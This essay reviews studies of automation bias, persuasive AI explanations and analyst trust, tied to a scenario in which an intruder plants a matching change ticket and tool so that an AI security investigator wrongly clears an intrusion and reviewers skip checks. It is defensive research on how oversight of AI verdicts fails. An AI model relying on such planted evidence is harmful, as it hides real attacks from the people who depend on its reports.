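Written arguments also have some effect on how plausible an answer seems. In *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025), people rated the plausibility of 200 answers to commonsense questions, with and without a model's arguments for or against them. The 3,000 ratings shifted in the direction of the arguments, and some implausible answers seemed more plausible. People need no special training to judge commonsense questions, so lack of expertise doesn't explain the shift.

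Jones and colleagues also varied whether students learned the right answer after each conversation. With this feedback, students came to follow an assistant 67% of the time if it had always been right and 21% of the time if it had always been wrong. Without it, the figures were 38% and 48%. A security centre that never learns which of its benign verdicts were wrong is in the same position as the students without feedback.

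### Which styles earned the most trust

Fan and colleagues varied the explanations using seven kinds of reasoning, three kinds of evidence, three tones and two kinds of formatting, for a total of 126 combinations. They ranked the combinations by how much people trusted wrong answers compared with correct ones. The top combination had step-by-step reasoning, cited evidence or statistics, a neutral tone and visual formatting, and it scored 0.91 points above the comparison. The second, at 0.86, also had cited evidence and a neutral tone. The researchers conclude that wrong explanations are most persuasive when they resemble expert communication.

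The ranking is weak evidence for this. The analysis covers 5,659 trials with wrong answers, an average of about 45 per combination, but the trials weren't evenly spread. Explanations used equations or proofs only for questions in mathematics and logic, which supplied 826 of the trials. Forty-two combinations included equations, so these averaged at most about 20 trials each, or about seven if the kinds of evidence were equally common in those subjects.

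Averages from so few ratings vary a lot by chance, so the combinations with the fewest trials tend to end up at the top or bottom of a ranking. Equations appear in a third of all combinations but in 15 of the 20 at the extremes, including all of the bottom ten. The low scores may also reflect the subject, since participants were generally good at distrusting wrong answers in mathematics.

Individual styles don't distinguish the most trusted combinations from the least trusted. Six of the ten most trusted combinations had a neutral tone, as did six of the ten least trusted. Step-by-step reasoning was in the most trusted combination, but also in several of the bottom ten, where it accompanied equations. These results therefore don't show that structure alone makes an explanation convincing.

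Comparing one feature at a time, across many combinations, is more reliable. In nearly every subject, explanations with citations or statistics earned more trust than those without outside evidence. A neutral tone earned more trust than flattery or sympathy in most technical subjects. Visual formatting, such as tables, bullet points and highlighting, raised trust in mathematics and logic but made little difference in other subjects.

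Jones and colleagues found a different pattern for tone, with flattery the strategy most closely associated with success in their conversations. They didn't assign strategies at random, so the assistants may have flattered people who were already starting to agree. Flattery may also work better in a conversation, where it can refer to something the person has said, than in a written explanation addressed to nobody in particular. Security reports normally have a neutral tone, so the benefit of citations matters more for them.

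### Citations that few people check

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (2025), Ding, Facciani and colleagues isolated the effect of citations more cleanly. They had 303 people ask a chatbot ten questions of their own and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Some people saw answers without citations, and others saw answers with one or five numbered links. For some of the people who saw links, the researchers replaced the real sources with random ones from other people's questions. Readers could discover this by hovering over a number to see the web address.

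Citations raised trust even when they were random, though by less. Five citations raised trust no more than one did. Readers checked the citations in only 193 of 1,976 answers (9.8%), and more than half of the people who saw citations never checked any. Trust was lower when readers checked, perhaps because people who already had doubts were more likely to check. When readers checked random citations, their average trust in the answer was 7.55, no higher than the 7.73 for answers without citations.

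This is good evidence that a citation can make people trust an answer even if they don't read the source. It is weaker evidence about wrong answers, because the researchers did not deliberately make any answers wrong, and extra trust in a correct answer does no harm.

A reader who checked one of Ding's random links could see that it was unrelated to the answer. But the planted ticket matches the report on the administrator's login, so a reviewer who checks it might become more confident.

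### Expressed certainty

A statement of certainty is even easier to add than a citation. *Seeing the Reasoning* (Sun, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested how such statements affected 68 people who used an AI to check facts. Each person saw six answers with step-by-step reasoning, which was correct in three and flawed in three. Some of the reasoning ended with a sentence describing the model as sure or unsure of its thinking, and the rest had no such sentence.

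| Condition | Answers accepted | Trust in the information, from 1 to 5 | Confidence in own decision, from 1 to 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model claims to be certain | 96% | 4.14 | 5.96 |
| No statement | 91% | 3.97 | 5.59 |
| Model claims to be uncertain | 84% | 3.75 | 5.31 |
| Correct reasoning | 94% | 4.09 | 5.77 |
| Flawed reasoning | 86% | 3.81 | 5.47 |

One sentence about the model's certainty changed acceptance by 12 percentage points, while a flaw in the reasoning changed it by 8. The sentence contained no information about the question. Following the model's stated certainty would have been sensible if it had matched the model's accuracy, but the researchers varied the two independently.

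The study does not seem to show that certainty makes people accept wrong answers. In the paper's printed example, the AI correctly says that Miami is not on the West Coast. The flawed version of the reasoning places Miami in California but still reaches that conclusion, so someone who accepted the answer was right to do so.

Sun and colleagues also compared reasoning that appeared immediately, after a delay or when the reader pressed a button. Acceptance was 89%, 95% and 88% respectively, with no significant difference. They call this a comparison of format, though it tests timing rather than layout. Each group had only 22 or 23 people, too few to detect a moderate effect.

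A confident tone seemed to reduce scrutiny in a 2025 study by Park, Deng and colleagues. *Critical or Compliant?* showed 800 people one everyday situation each, with a picture and a model's reasoning about whether someone's behaviour was morally acceptable. When the model's verdict was wrong, 62.3% of people reported an error in neutrally worded reasoning and 52.0% in confidently worded reasoning. Hedged wording made almost no difference compared with neutral wording, at 61.5%.

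Park and colleagues describe this as a fall in error detection. However, the averages match their other results only if the averages include cases with sound reasoning, where there was no error to find. Some of the fall could therefore be a drop in false alarms. Confident wording did lower detection in a breakdown by type of flaw, particularly for missing steps, so the effect may well be real, but it is quite uncertain. If participants were split evenly between the tones, each figure comes from about 133 people, and the 10-point difference is about 1.7 standard errors.

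The confident wording hardly changed what people thought of the wrong verdicts. On seven-point scales, agreement was 2.46 with confident wording and 2.52 with neutral wording, and trust was 1.76 and 1.78 respectively. Confident wording may discourage readers from looking for faults even if it doesn't persuade them to accept the conclusion.

### Agreement with the verdict

In the main part of Park's experiment, some people saw sound reasoning and others saw reasoning with a missing step, a contradiction or an invented detail. The researchers counted a verdict as correct if it matched the majority view in an existing collection of moral judgments, which is a looser standard than a right answer in mathematics.

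| Verdict | Reasoning | People who reported an error | Agreement, from 1 to 7 | Trust, from 1 to 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Sound | 4% | 5.86 | 4.45 |
| Correct | Missing step | 31% | 5.15 | 3.72 |
| Correct | Contradiction | 55% | 4.62 | 3.10 |
| Correct | Invented detail | 51% | 4.68 | 3.02 |
| Wrong | Sound | 27% | 2.54 | 1.97 |
| Wrong | Missing step | 48% | 2.81 | 1.98 |
| Wrong | Contradiction | 82% | 2.45 | 1.55 |
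| Wrong | Invented detail | 78% | 2.07 | 1.43 |

People reported the same kinds of flaw much less often when the verdict was correct and presumably one they agreed with. They also reported errors in 27% of the sound arguments for wrong verdicts, compared with 4% of those for correct ones. Agreement and trust had a correlation of 0.82. People seem to have judged the reasoning partly by whether they agreed with its conclusion.

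Sound arguments for wrong verdicts earned an average agreement of only 2.54, which is evidence against the idea that orderly reasoning can make any conclusion convincing. But nearly everyone has moral opinions that help them resist a bad argument, while a security reviewer may have no opinion about whether a particular login was planned work. Since most alerts are false alarms, she also expects the verdict to be "benign". If people look less closely at reasoning when it reaches the conclusion they expected, she is more likely to accept an explanation that wrongly closes an alert.

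Missing steps were the hardest flaw to notice. Only about half of Park's participants noticed one, even when the verdict was wrong. Missing steps are also the closest flaw to the one in the administrator's case, where the report leaves out who could have filed the ticket. The comparison is imperfect because the researchers removed steps from a complete argument, and some of those steps may have been too obvious to need stating.

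### What this implies for a hypothesis matrix

None of these experiments tested a hypothesis matrix. The grid experiments with students and military analysts came closer, but they measured how people used the evidence in the grid, not whether the grid made them trust an AI's verdict. How persuasive a matrix is therefore has to be inferred from the features it shares with other explanations.

A matrix that compares hypotheses against evidence has several of the features that can make a wrong explanation convincing. Each row refers to a piece of evidence, much as a citation does. The marks are neutral in tone. The columns show the steps of the comparison, and a blank cell where an inconsistency could have been marked can look like a test that the favoured hypothesis passed. A column with no inconsistencies may suggest certainty even if the matrix doesn't express it in words.

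The evidence is fairly good for citations, and statements of certainty changed people's decisions in a small experiment. Layout has the least support. Visual formatting had a weak effect in Fan's study, and *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025) concluded that format did not matter. It compared rules, visual displays and plain language as explanations of software that searches for good settings. All three raised the total trust score above its baseline, though rules raised five of the six components of trust, visual displays three and plain language one.

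If a matrix does make reviewers more trusting, it is more likely because its rows cite real records than because it arranges them in a grid. A paragraph citing the same ticket and maintenance tool might then be about as convincing. The matrix could also make reviewers less trusting, because its column for the intruder reminds them of that possibility. In the administrator's case, though, the planted ticket would count as evidence against an intruder.

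## How a finished analysis reduces checking

A reviewer who trusts the report on the administrator's login can still check the ticketing system to see who filed the change ticket, but she is less likely to do so, according to premise 5 of the laundering argument. Psychologists called this kind of lapse automation bias and were studying it in aircraft cockpits long before language models existed.

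### Automation bias, complacency and delegation

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated recommendation instead of searching for and weighing information oneself. It leads to errors of omission, in which a person misses a problem because the system didn't report it. For example, a pilot might overlook falling oil pressure because no warning appeared. It also leads to errors of commission, in which a person follows a wrong recommendation that other available information contradicts, such as shutting down a healthy engine because the computer reported a fire when the instruments showed none.

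Errors of commission can be fatal. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* describes how the US Army's Patriot missile system mistakenly attacked a British Tornado and an American F/A-18 during the 2003 Iraq War, killing three aircrew. Investigators found that the operators had deferred to the system.

Some people who make this kind of error never look at the contradicting information, but others look at it and explain it away or fail to take it in. Counting how often reviewers open the original records would therefore miss part of the problem.

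Complacency means watching an automated system too little, usually because other tasks compete for attention. A person can be complacent even about a machine that makes no recommendations. In a 2010 review, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey argued that complacency and automation bias overlap because both depend on where people direct their attention. Both differ from trust, since a reviewer can trust a report and still check it.

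Automation bias is hardest to distinguish from rational delegation, which means skipping a check because it would be expected to cost more than it saves. Suppose that checking a benign verdict takes 20 minutes, that one verdict in 100 is wrong, and that a check exposes 70% of the wrong ones. Reviewers would then find one error in about 143 checks, or 48 hours of work. Checking is worthwhile for the organisation if a missed intrusion costs more than 48 hours of an analyst's time, as it often would. But the reviewer has to do the checking while the organisation bears the loss from a missed intrusion, so she may sensibly skip a check that her employer would want.

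Better models worsen this conflict. If only one verdict in 1,000 were wrong, finding an error would take 476 hours. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* reports a similar conclusion from research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, that motivating people to oversee AI systems properly becomes harder and more expensive as the systems become more reliable.

An explanation could make an AI's work easier to check, but only if checking the explanation takes less effort than doing the task. Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* describes an experiment in which people could check an AI's work on a reading task either by doing the task themselves or by examining its summary and explanation. Both took about the same effort, and people tended to accept the AI's decision. A reviewer verifying every row of a hypothesis matrix has a similar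 problem, because she has to repeat most of the investigation.

### The flight-simulator experiments

The best-known early experiment is by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?* They compared people's errors in a simulated flight task with and without a very reliable but imperfect computer that monitored the aircraft's systems and recommended decisions. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), half of the 80 student volunteers had the computer's help. The students without it did better and had much higher response rates.

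*Automation* reports a comparison of people with and without an aid on exactly the same events, and concludes that having the aid caused the errors of omission. General carelessness would not explain the difference, because it would affect both groups. The paper also found that the aid modestly improved performance on the events where it worked properly.

So an aid can help in most situations and do harm in the few where it fails. The overall result of an experiment depends on how many failures the researchers include, and participants can score well on average but still do badly when the aid fails. The participants were also students in a simulator, responding to short computer prompts. The experiments show that people may stop checking when a machine appears to be checking on their behalf, but they can't show how a page of reasons would change that effect.

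### When the recommendation is to do nothing

Accepting a wrong benign verdict combines the two kinds of error. The reviewer follows bad advice, an error of commission, and a real intrusion goes unanswered, the usual result of an error of omission. A pilot who follows bad advice often has to do something noticeable, such as shutting down an engine, and so has a reason to hesitate. The reviewer of the administrator's login has less reason to hesitate, because following the advice only requires approving the closure.

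The lack of an alarm reassures her, and so does the report, because it cites records that she would probably have looked up herself. A further check can therefore feel like repeating finished work.

If she skips that check, nothing will show her that she should have made it. *Innovating with Generative AI* (2026) makes the same point about companies that screen new ideas, where the failures of screening are "by construction, invisible". A company doesn't learn whether an idea it rejected would have succeeded, much as a security centre doesn't learn whether an alert it closed would have revealed an intrusion. An experiment on screening ideas is therefore one of the closest available substitutes for an experiment on closing alerts.

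### Rejecting ideas on an AI's advice

*The Narrative AI Advantage* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) reports a study conducted with MIT Solve, which holds annual competitions for projects with a social purpose. In its 2024 global health competition, 72 experts and 156 community screeners judged whether each of 48 real entries should advance to the next stage. GPT-4 recommended passing or failing each entry and named the criteria behind any failure. Each screener worked under two of three conditions: no AI, the AI's recommendation alone, or the recommendation with a written rationale.

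With either form of AI help, screeners were 9 percentage points more likely to fail an entry. The rationale made no significant difference when the AI failed an entry on objective criteria. When the AI failed one on subjective criteria, screeners followed the recommendation 12 points more often if they saw a rationale. This makes sense if people rely on an argument when they have no fact to look up. In the administrator's case, an analyst can look up the ticket but has to judge whether it makes the login harmless, and the rationale supplies a judgment.

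A later version of the paper, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), covers 3,002 decisions. Screeners with AI help were 19% more likely to agree with the AI's recommendations, especially when it advised rejection. Screeners given AI recommendations made better decisions than those working alone, but adding rationales brought no further improvement.

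The newest version is more critical of rationales. Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, quotes its finding that recommendations improved decisions only when they came without rationales, although people followed them more often when rationales were included. Screeners who saw rationales were particularly likely to follow advice to reject, so they rejected more entries that an independent panel of experts would have advanced. All the versions describe the same experiment, so the conclusion about rationales seems to depend partly on how the researchers analyse the decisions.

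The rationale also appears to have had less effect than the recommendation itself. *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, a summary of the research by the technology company Okoone, puts agreement with the AI at roughly 75% with or without a rationale, compared with 54% among people who never saw its advice. If those figures are right, the recommendation alone produced nearly all of the average increase in agreement, and the rationale mainly affected rejections.

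Okoone also reports that the rationales led screeners to advance fewer entries, both weak and strong. Part of the effect seems to be that screeners became stricter overall.

In the passage Wright quotes, the researchers also argue that rationales suppress "productive overrides", cases where a person rightly goes against the AI, by "substituting persuasive text for independent verification". This is very close to premise 5. However, the earlier version's evidence about checking consists of mouse clicks. When the AI failed an entry on objective criteria, screeners who clicked more were more likely to override it, particularly if they had a rationale. Looking harder may have led them to disagree, but they may also have clicked more because they already disagreed.

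#### How much this resembles closing an alert

Rejecting an entry and closing an alert both end the reviewer's work on a case. Reviewers make these decisions many times, in a long queue where only a few cases are important. A reviewer who relies too heavily on the AI will therefore discard cases that deserved another look in both settings.

But rejecting an entry is also the cautious choice, because a bad project could waste money, whereas closing an alert is the less cautious choice. Okoone reports that the researchers partly attribute the effect on rejections to negativity bias, the tendency to give bad news more weight than good. If that is the main cause, a rationale in a security centre should have its greatest effect when the model labels an alert malicious, and might make reviewers more careful. The researchers suggest that explanations could support conservative decisions in fraud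 detection and compliance.

If people followed the advice to reject because rejecting was the easy way to finish, the result does apply to benign verdicts. The experiment can't separate ease from caution, since rejecting an entry was both easy and cautious. A test on security alerts could, because there the cautious verdict creates more work. The experiment's benchmark is also more subjective than a security case's, since a panel of four experts judged which health projects were promising, while an intrusion either happened or didn't.

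### Knowledge the model doesn't have

A reviewer sometimes knows something the model couldn't have found in the records. She may remember that the administrator is on holiday, or that anyone in the company can file a change ticket. Review is most valuable in these cases, if she uses what she knows.

*Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (Chen, Gao and Liang, 2025) tested whether people do. Its 752 online participants played hiring managers and predicted whether each candidate should be hired, using ten past decisions as a guide. For the first 20 candidates, they and the AI both saw ratings for education and experience. For the next 20, the participants also saw a rating for personality fit, which counted more than either other rating. The researchers told them explicitly that the AI didn't have the personality rating.

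Participants made their own decision on each candidate, then saw the AI's recommendation and decided again, earning 7.5 cents for every correct decision. One group saw only the words "AI is thinking" before the recommendation. Another saw brief reasoning, and a third saw a longer version with three arguments for the same conclusion. Nobody learned during the experiment which decisions were right.

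| Result | No reasoning | Brief reasoning | Extensive reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final agreement with the AI, same information | 88.7% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
| Final agreement with the AI, participant knows more | 77.3% | 81.3% | 81.7% |
| Gain in accuracy from the extra information | 18.2 points | 16.2 points | 15.0 points |

Participants in every group relied less on the AI when they had information it lacked, but reliance fell less among those who saw reasoning. With the extra information, they agreed with the AI about four percentage points more often than people who saw no reasoning, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. The length of the reasoning had no clear effect. If that holds in security work, shortening a report from a full matrix to a paragraph would not restore the reviewer's independence.

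Chen and colleagues conclude that the AI's reasoning crowds out people's own knowledge. The agreement rates support this, but the gains in accuracy are weaker evidence than they look. Each gain is the difference between a group's accuracy with and without the extra information. The researchers say that reasoning modestly improved accuracy when people and the AI had the same information, so the groups that saw it started from a higher level and had less room to gain. Those groups could therefore have gained less and still reached much the same final accuracy. People in all three groups also used most of what they knew, since even the smallest gain was 15 points.

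The missing fact was easier to notice in the experiment than it would be in a security review. Participants saw it as a number on the screen, and the instructions said that the AI lacked it. A security reviewer has to remember the relevant fact, realise that the model didn't have it, and see why it matters. A report that reads as complete gives her no sign that a fact is missing, so the effect on her may be larger than the four points measured in the experiment. However, she may trust her knowledge of her own organisation more than these participants trusted what they knew about invented job candidates.

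### Who feels responsible for the decision

A reviewer may also check less because she feels the decision belongs to the system. Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues looked for this effect in 200 people recruited online (*Unveiling the hidden layer*, 2026). Each person judged whether 12 cars were worth more or less than $15,000 and could change each answer after seeing an AI's estimate. The AI also showed 102 of them how the car's features had affected its estimate, while the other 98 saw no explanation. The researchers altered some of the input data so that the AI was wrong half the time, and they gave participants no feedback.

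The researchers counted a negative consultation when someone switched from a correct answer to the AI's wrong one, and a positive consultation when someone switched from a wrong answer to the AI's correct one. People averaged about 1.0 negative and 0.6 positive consultations over the 12 cars, so switching to the AI's answer hurt slightly more often than it helped.

The paper's main result comes from a statistical model of people's questionnaire answers. People who found the AI more transparent also thought it more competent and held it more responsible for the outcome, and both beliefs were associated with more negative consultations. The combined path through these beliefs had a coefficient of 0.43. Transparency by itself reduced negative consultations, with a coefficient of −0.26, so the net effect was 0.17, toward more negative consultations.

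However, only the explanations were randomly assigned, and their own effect was small. The published correlation between seeing explanations and making negative consultations is 0.105, equivalent to about 0.3 extra mistakes per person over 12 cars. Chance alone would produce a difference that large about one time in seven, so the experiment doesn't establish that explanations made people follow more wrong advice.

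The results on responsibility could also mean that following the AI's advice led participants to see it as responsible, rather than the reverse. Participants filled in the questionnaire after the task, and one item asked whether the outcome was the "responsibility (contribution) of the AI". Someone who had followed the AI on several cars could truthfully agree, because the AI had contributed more.

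An older study points to the same connection and has the same weakness. Mosier, Skitka and Heers had pilots fly scenarios in which the automation sometimes failed. Pilots who said they felt accountable for their performance were more likely to double-check the automation and made fewer errors. But the researchers' attempt to create accountability in the experiment had no significant effect. Careful pilots may both feel accountable and check more, without one causing the other. If so, a line in the report reminding the reviewer that the decision is hers would do little to increase checking.

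The pilots also tended to "remember" expected signals that had never appeared. A reviewer who is asked why she approved a closure might similarly recall evidence of planned work that she never looked at, so a centre that asks its reviewers whether they checked will not necessarily get an accurate answer.

### How many false closures survive

The cost of less checking depends on how often the model is wrong, how often reviewers re-check its verdicts and how many errors they find when they do:

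false closures = wrong benign verdicts × (1 − share re-checked × share of errors found)

Suppose a centre receives 1,000 benign verdicts, of which 10 are wrong (all figures here are invented). If the model returns bare verdicts, reviewers re-check 40% of them and catch 70% of the errors among those. On average, they catch 2.8 errors and leave 7.2 as false closures. If the model returns the same verdicts with well-organised reasoning, reviewers re-check only 15%. At the same detection rate, they catch 1.05 errors on average and leave 8.95, so false closures rise by about a quarter because reviewers check less.

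A structured investigation may also make fewer mistakes, as the Oslo experiment with server logs suggests. If it lowered the number of wrong verdicts from 10 to about 8, the reduction in errors would offset the reduction in checking. At 5 wrong verdicts, only about 4.5 false closures would survive review, far fewer than with bare verdicts. Checking less can do only limited harm because even reviewers who re-check 40% of verdicts miss 72% of the errors.

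The fall from 40% to 15% is also larger than the experiments support. None of them measured how often security staff re-check a verdict, and the four-point change in Chen's study is a change in agreement, which is different from re-checking. If re-checking fell only from 40% to 35%, about 7.6 of the original 10 errors would survive, and the investigator would need to make only 5% fewer mistakes to compensate. For ordinary errors, the case for structured investigation is strong.

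Reviewers could also catch as many errors by re-checking 15% of verdicts as they used to by re-checking 40%, if the verdicts they chose were nearly three times as likely to be wrong as the average. This would save 250 checks and is the best argument for delegation. But reviewers would need some sign of which verdicts are doubtful. An intruder who has arranged a ticket and a matching tool has removed the obvious signs, so reviewers who concentrate on untidy cases will not re-check the intruder's case.

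### Why the average doesn't protect the prepared cases

A gain in average accuracy may come entirely from cases without planted evidence. Suppose six of the 10 wrong verdicts are ordinary mistakes and four result from planted evidence. A structured investigation cuts the ordinary mistakes to one because the AI searches more widely. But the AI still finds the planted tickets and treats them as genuine, so the other four errors remain.

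| Invented figures for 1,000 benign verdicts | Bare verdicts | Reasoned reports |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong verdicts from ordinary mistakes | 6 | 1 |
| Wrong verdicts from planted evidence | 4 | 4 |
| Share of verdicts re-checked | 40% | 15% |
| Ordinary mistakes that survive | 4.3 | 0.9 |
| Planted cases that survive | 2.9 | 3.6 |
| All false closures | 7.2 | 4.5 |

The centre has 38% fewer false closures, but 24% more of the prepared intrusions get through. Both changes come from the same reports. Reduced checking does little harm where the model has stopped making mistakes, but it does its full harm in cases where the model is as wrong as before.

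This calculation assumes that a re-check exposes 70% of planted evidence, the same share as for ordinary mistakes. That is generous, because a planted ticket matches the report. If re-checks exposed only 30% of planted evidence, the number of prepared cases that survive would rise from about 3.5 to 3.8, or by 9%. Skipping a re-check makes less difference when the re-check is weaker, but more of these intrusions would then succeed under either system.

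The number of prepared cases won't necessarily stay at four, either. An intruder, unlike a failing engine, can choose the kind of login that the investigator usually explains away. If the improved system led enough intruders to use this method that the prepared cases doubled to eight, about eight false closures would survive, more than the centre had with bare verdicts. A test on ordinary alerts would still show the original improvement.

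## Whether security analysts resist convincing but wrong reports

Most participants in these experiments were students, online workers and members of the public, not security analysts. They judged exam answers, moral dilemmas and invented job candidates. An analyst who reviews the administrator's login knows what intrusions look like, can open the original records and has learned to be suspicious. Analysts might therefore be much less inclined to accept a convincing but wrong report, in which case premises 4 and 5 of the laundering argument would not hold in a security centre.

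Lay participants who relied on their own knowledge trusted wrong answers less, so knowledge gave them some protection. But analysts also turn to a model when they lack the knowledge themselves. One practitioner in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026) gave a model a device's documentation and log file because "I'm not familiar with these wireless controller logs". General experience with intrusions would not help an analyst spot many of the mistakes a model could make about that device.

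### A trial with professional analysts

*Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) is the closest thing to a direct test. In this Microsoft study of the company's own phishing triage agent, 167 professional security analysts each judged whether 25 real emails reported by Microsoft employees were malicious. A control group of 52 worked without the agent. Another 56 saw the agent's verdict on every email and could open a file with a brief justification. Everyone had access to the same screenshots, message source, links and attachments.

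The agent had made no mistakes on these emails, so Bono created some. For one malicious email that imitated Microsoft 365, Bono changed the agent's verdict to "non-malicious" and used the justification from a genuine Microsoft 365 email. Each queue contained one wrong verdict of this kind and one harmless email labeled malicious.

| Email | Agent's verdict | Errors by analysts with the agent | Errors by analysts without it |
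|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | Non-malicious (wrong) | 46% | 17% |
| Harmless | Non-malicious (right) | 14% | 35% |
| Malicious | Malicious (right) | 12% | 18% |
| Harmless | Malicious (wrong) | 54% | 48% |

Wrong benign verdicts made professionals miss far more threats, and this result is very unlikely to be due to chance. The trial's abstract emphasizes that analysts were not prone to rubber-stamping the agent's malicious verdicts. That is fair, but each analyst saw only one wrong malicious verdict, so the true increase in errors could be anywhere from zero to about 25 percentage points. The first row of the table is the relevant one for false closures.

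The agent seems to have made analysts more willing to call an email harmless, with less effect on how well they told harmless emails from malicious ones. Their sensitivity, calculated from the first two rows, was 1.18 with the agent's benign verdicts and 1.34 without them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Their criterion shifted by about 0.8 towards "non-malicious", much more than in the word-theme experiment.

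That shift may have been sensible. Bono told the analysts that about 95% of the agent's "non-malicious" verdicts were right, which was true of their queues. They earned four points for recognising a malicious email and one for recognising a harmless one. Leaving aside the bonus for speed, calling an email malicious had the higher expected score once the probability that it was malicious passed 20%. An email the agent had cleared had about a 5% chance of being malicious before the analyst examined it, so the analyst needed evidence nearly five times as probable in a malicious email as in a harmless one to justify overruling the agent.

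The order of the emails may explain part of the effect. The agent put the emails it considered malicious first, so the malicious email it wrongly cleared always came later, among 19 harmless ones, while the control group saw the emails in random order. A third group of 59 analysts saw the agent's order without its verdicts, but the published comparison of errors covers only the other two groups. The trial also can't show what the justifications added to the verdicts, because every analyst who saw the verdicts could also open the justifications, and some may never have done so.

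More years of experience did not obviously help. Analysts with a year or less in the job recognised 8 to 9 percentage points more of the malicious emails than the rest. Bono suggests this is probably because junior staff spend more of their day on this task.

Microsoft's product closes the emails it judges harmless without showing them to an analyst. Bono argues that reviewing them would bring minimal protection because analysts tend to agree with the agent. But review gave more than minimal protection in the trial. Analysts caught 54% of the threats that the agent had wrongly judged harmless, all of which would have got through without review. They also raised about 2.7 false alarms for every 19 harmless emails.

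These analysts could open the same records that 83% of their unaided colleagues used to recognise the threat. The reviewer of the administrator's login is worse off, because the only record that would show who filed the ticket is one she may not think to open.

### Smaller studies of assisted decisions

*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) describes an AI assistant in a working security centre and concludes that its analysts stayed vigilant. The analysts and the assistant agreed on 72 verdicts and disagreed on seven. In all seven, the assistant called the ticket malicious and the analyst closed it as benign, although only one was a clear error by the assistant. These analysts didn't defer to the assistant, but none of the seven disagreements involved overruling a benign verdict, which is what an analyst must do to catch a threat the assistant has wrongly called benign.

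*LLMs in Cybersecurity* (Pekaric, Zech and Mattson, 2025) warns that people may accept confident but wrong suggestions on difficult security problems. Its evidence comes from two focus groups of master's students, 11 without a language model and 10 who could use any model they liked. The students with a model did better on the easier tasks. On one harmless message, 88% of them answered correctly, compared with 18% of the others. Their results on the hard tasks were mixed, and their answers to one question about defence strategies were inconsistent.

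These results do not fully support the warning. Nobody deliberately gave students wrong advice, and the comparison included no record of how a model alone would have answered, so a student's wrong answer may have been the student's own. Pekaric and colleagues recommend adding a model-only condition in future studies.

In a simulated triage exercise described in *Calibrating Trust in AI-Driven Cyber Defences* (Malamas and Koutras, 2026), participants accepted assertive recommendations more often than hedged ones, and several mentioned the system's tone when explaining why. Participants who received good advice early gradually came to accept nearly everything, while those who received misleading advice early stayed sceptical even after the system improved.

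These findings are all plausible, and the result on wording agrees with the lay experiments on expressed certainty. But the paper doesn't give the number of participants or the size of the effects, and some participants were not professional analysts. According to the paper, everyone saw the same alerts in the same order with the same system behaviour, so it is unclear how only some of them could have received misleading advice early.

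*Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (Rajhans, 2026) compared four formats for explaining an AI's recommendation. Twelve analysts and twelve graduate students each triaged four alerts per format.

| Explanation | Correct decisions | Trust, from 0 to 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence display | 65% | 54.2 |
| Short prose rationale | 71% | 62.7 |
| What would change the verdict | 78% | 71.4 |
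| Confidence display with an optional rationale | 82% | 77.9 |

The prose rationale went from observation through reasoning to conclusion in two or three sentences. Rajhans reports that novices sometimes accepted it uncritically, whereas several practitioners hesitated to trust prose and professionals preferred more structured or editable explanations. This gives the expertise objection some support, but it also suggests that analysts who are wary of a paragraph may be less wary of a table. The paper doesn't give separate scores for the two groups or for wrong recommendations, and no one worked without an explanation, so it can't show whether the analysts' hesitation helped them reject bad advice.

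### What analysts say they would accept

For *Too Much to Trust?*, Rastogi, Pant and colleagues (2025) surveyed 248 people who work in security operations and interviewed 24. Participants were consistently willing to accept less accurate output if the explanation seemed relevant and backed by evidence.

Laundering seems to exploit this attitude, since the explanation for the administrator's login is both relevant and backed by evidence. There is still a reasonable case for the attitude. An analyst can correct a less accurate tool that shows its evidence, and may do better with it than with a more accurate tool that shows none. One interviewee argued that extra information that was right 60% of the time would still save time, and that users would learn from experience when to doubt it. But people rarely discover that a benign verdict was wrong, so users would seldom learn when to doubt one.

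Other interviewees wanted less explanation. Several said that during triage they would skip long reasoning and go straight to the key indicators and next steps. Rastogi and colleagues used the interviews to draw a curve in which trust rises with moderate detail and falls with too much. If that curve is right, analysts could trust a long matrix less than a short rationale.

None of this measures what analysts do when a report is wrong. In a simulated comparison in the paper, analysts using its proposed adaptive explanations matched their trust to the model's confidence 82% of the time, compared with 64% for those using basic explanations. But the methods section describes the survey and interviews but not this comparison, and a model's confidence can be high when its verdict is wrong.

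*Trust and Calibration in AI-mediated Decision Support under Conditions of Risk*, which concerns decision support in general, found that people who reported less trust did not consistently rely on the system less. So analysts who call themselves sceptical may still accept most of what they read, and those who say they would accept a weaker tool might check it carefully.

Their scepticism may also be directed at the wrong kind of error for this problem. OODA Loop's *Best defense against AI attacks turns out to be a skeptical human* quotes Matt Bromiley, a SANS instructor, as saying that practitioners are comfortable letting AI classify threats but far less comfortable letting it "confirm a true positive". That caution guards more against making a wrong accusation than against wrongly dismissing a real threat.

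### Right verdicts without the right reasons

To judge a report's reasoning, a reviewer needs some idea of the right reasons. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) tested whether analysts could explain their own verdicts. They gave 12 full-time analysts at a European security centre six cases from the centre's recent alarms. The analysts had 30 minutes and their usual tools, but no AI. For each case, they decided whether the alarm was real and wrote down why.

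The analysts were right in 60 of 72 decisions (83%) and gave the correct reason in 22, which is 37% of the correct decisions and 31% of all decisions. The paper's abstract gives 39%, which leaves out the decisions without an explanation. The 83% is a little less impressive than it sounds, because the researchers classed four of the six cases as false alarms, so an analyst who always answered "false alarm" would have scored 67%.

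In one case, developers' traffic set off alerts even though a firewall rule specifically allowed it. Eleven analysts correctly called it a false alarm, but only one of them could explain why. Some of the others confirmed that the activity had simply looked normal to them. Analysts who reason this way could also wrongly dismiss the administrator's login, because the intruder uses the ticket and tool to make it look normal.

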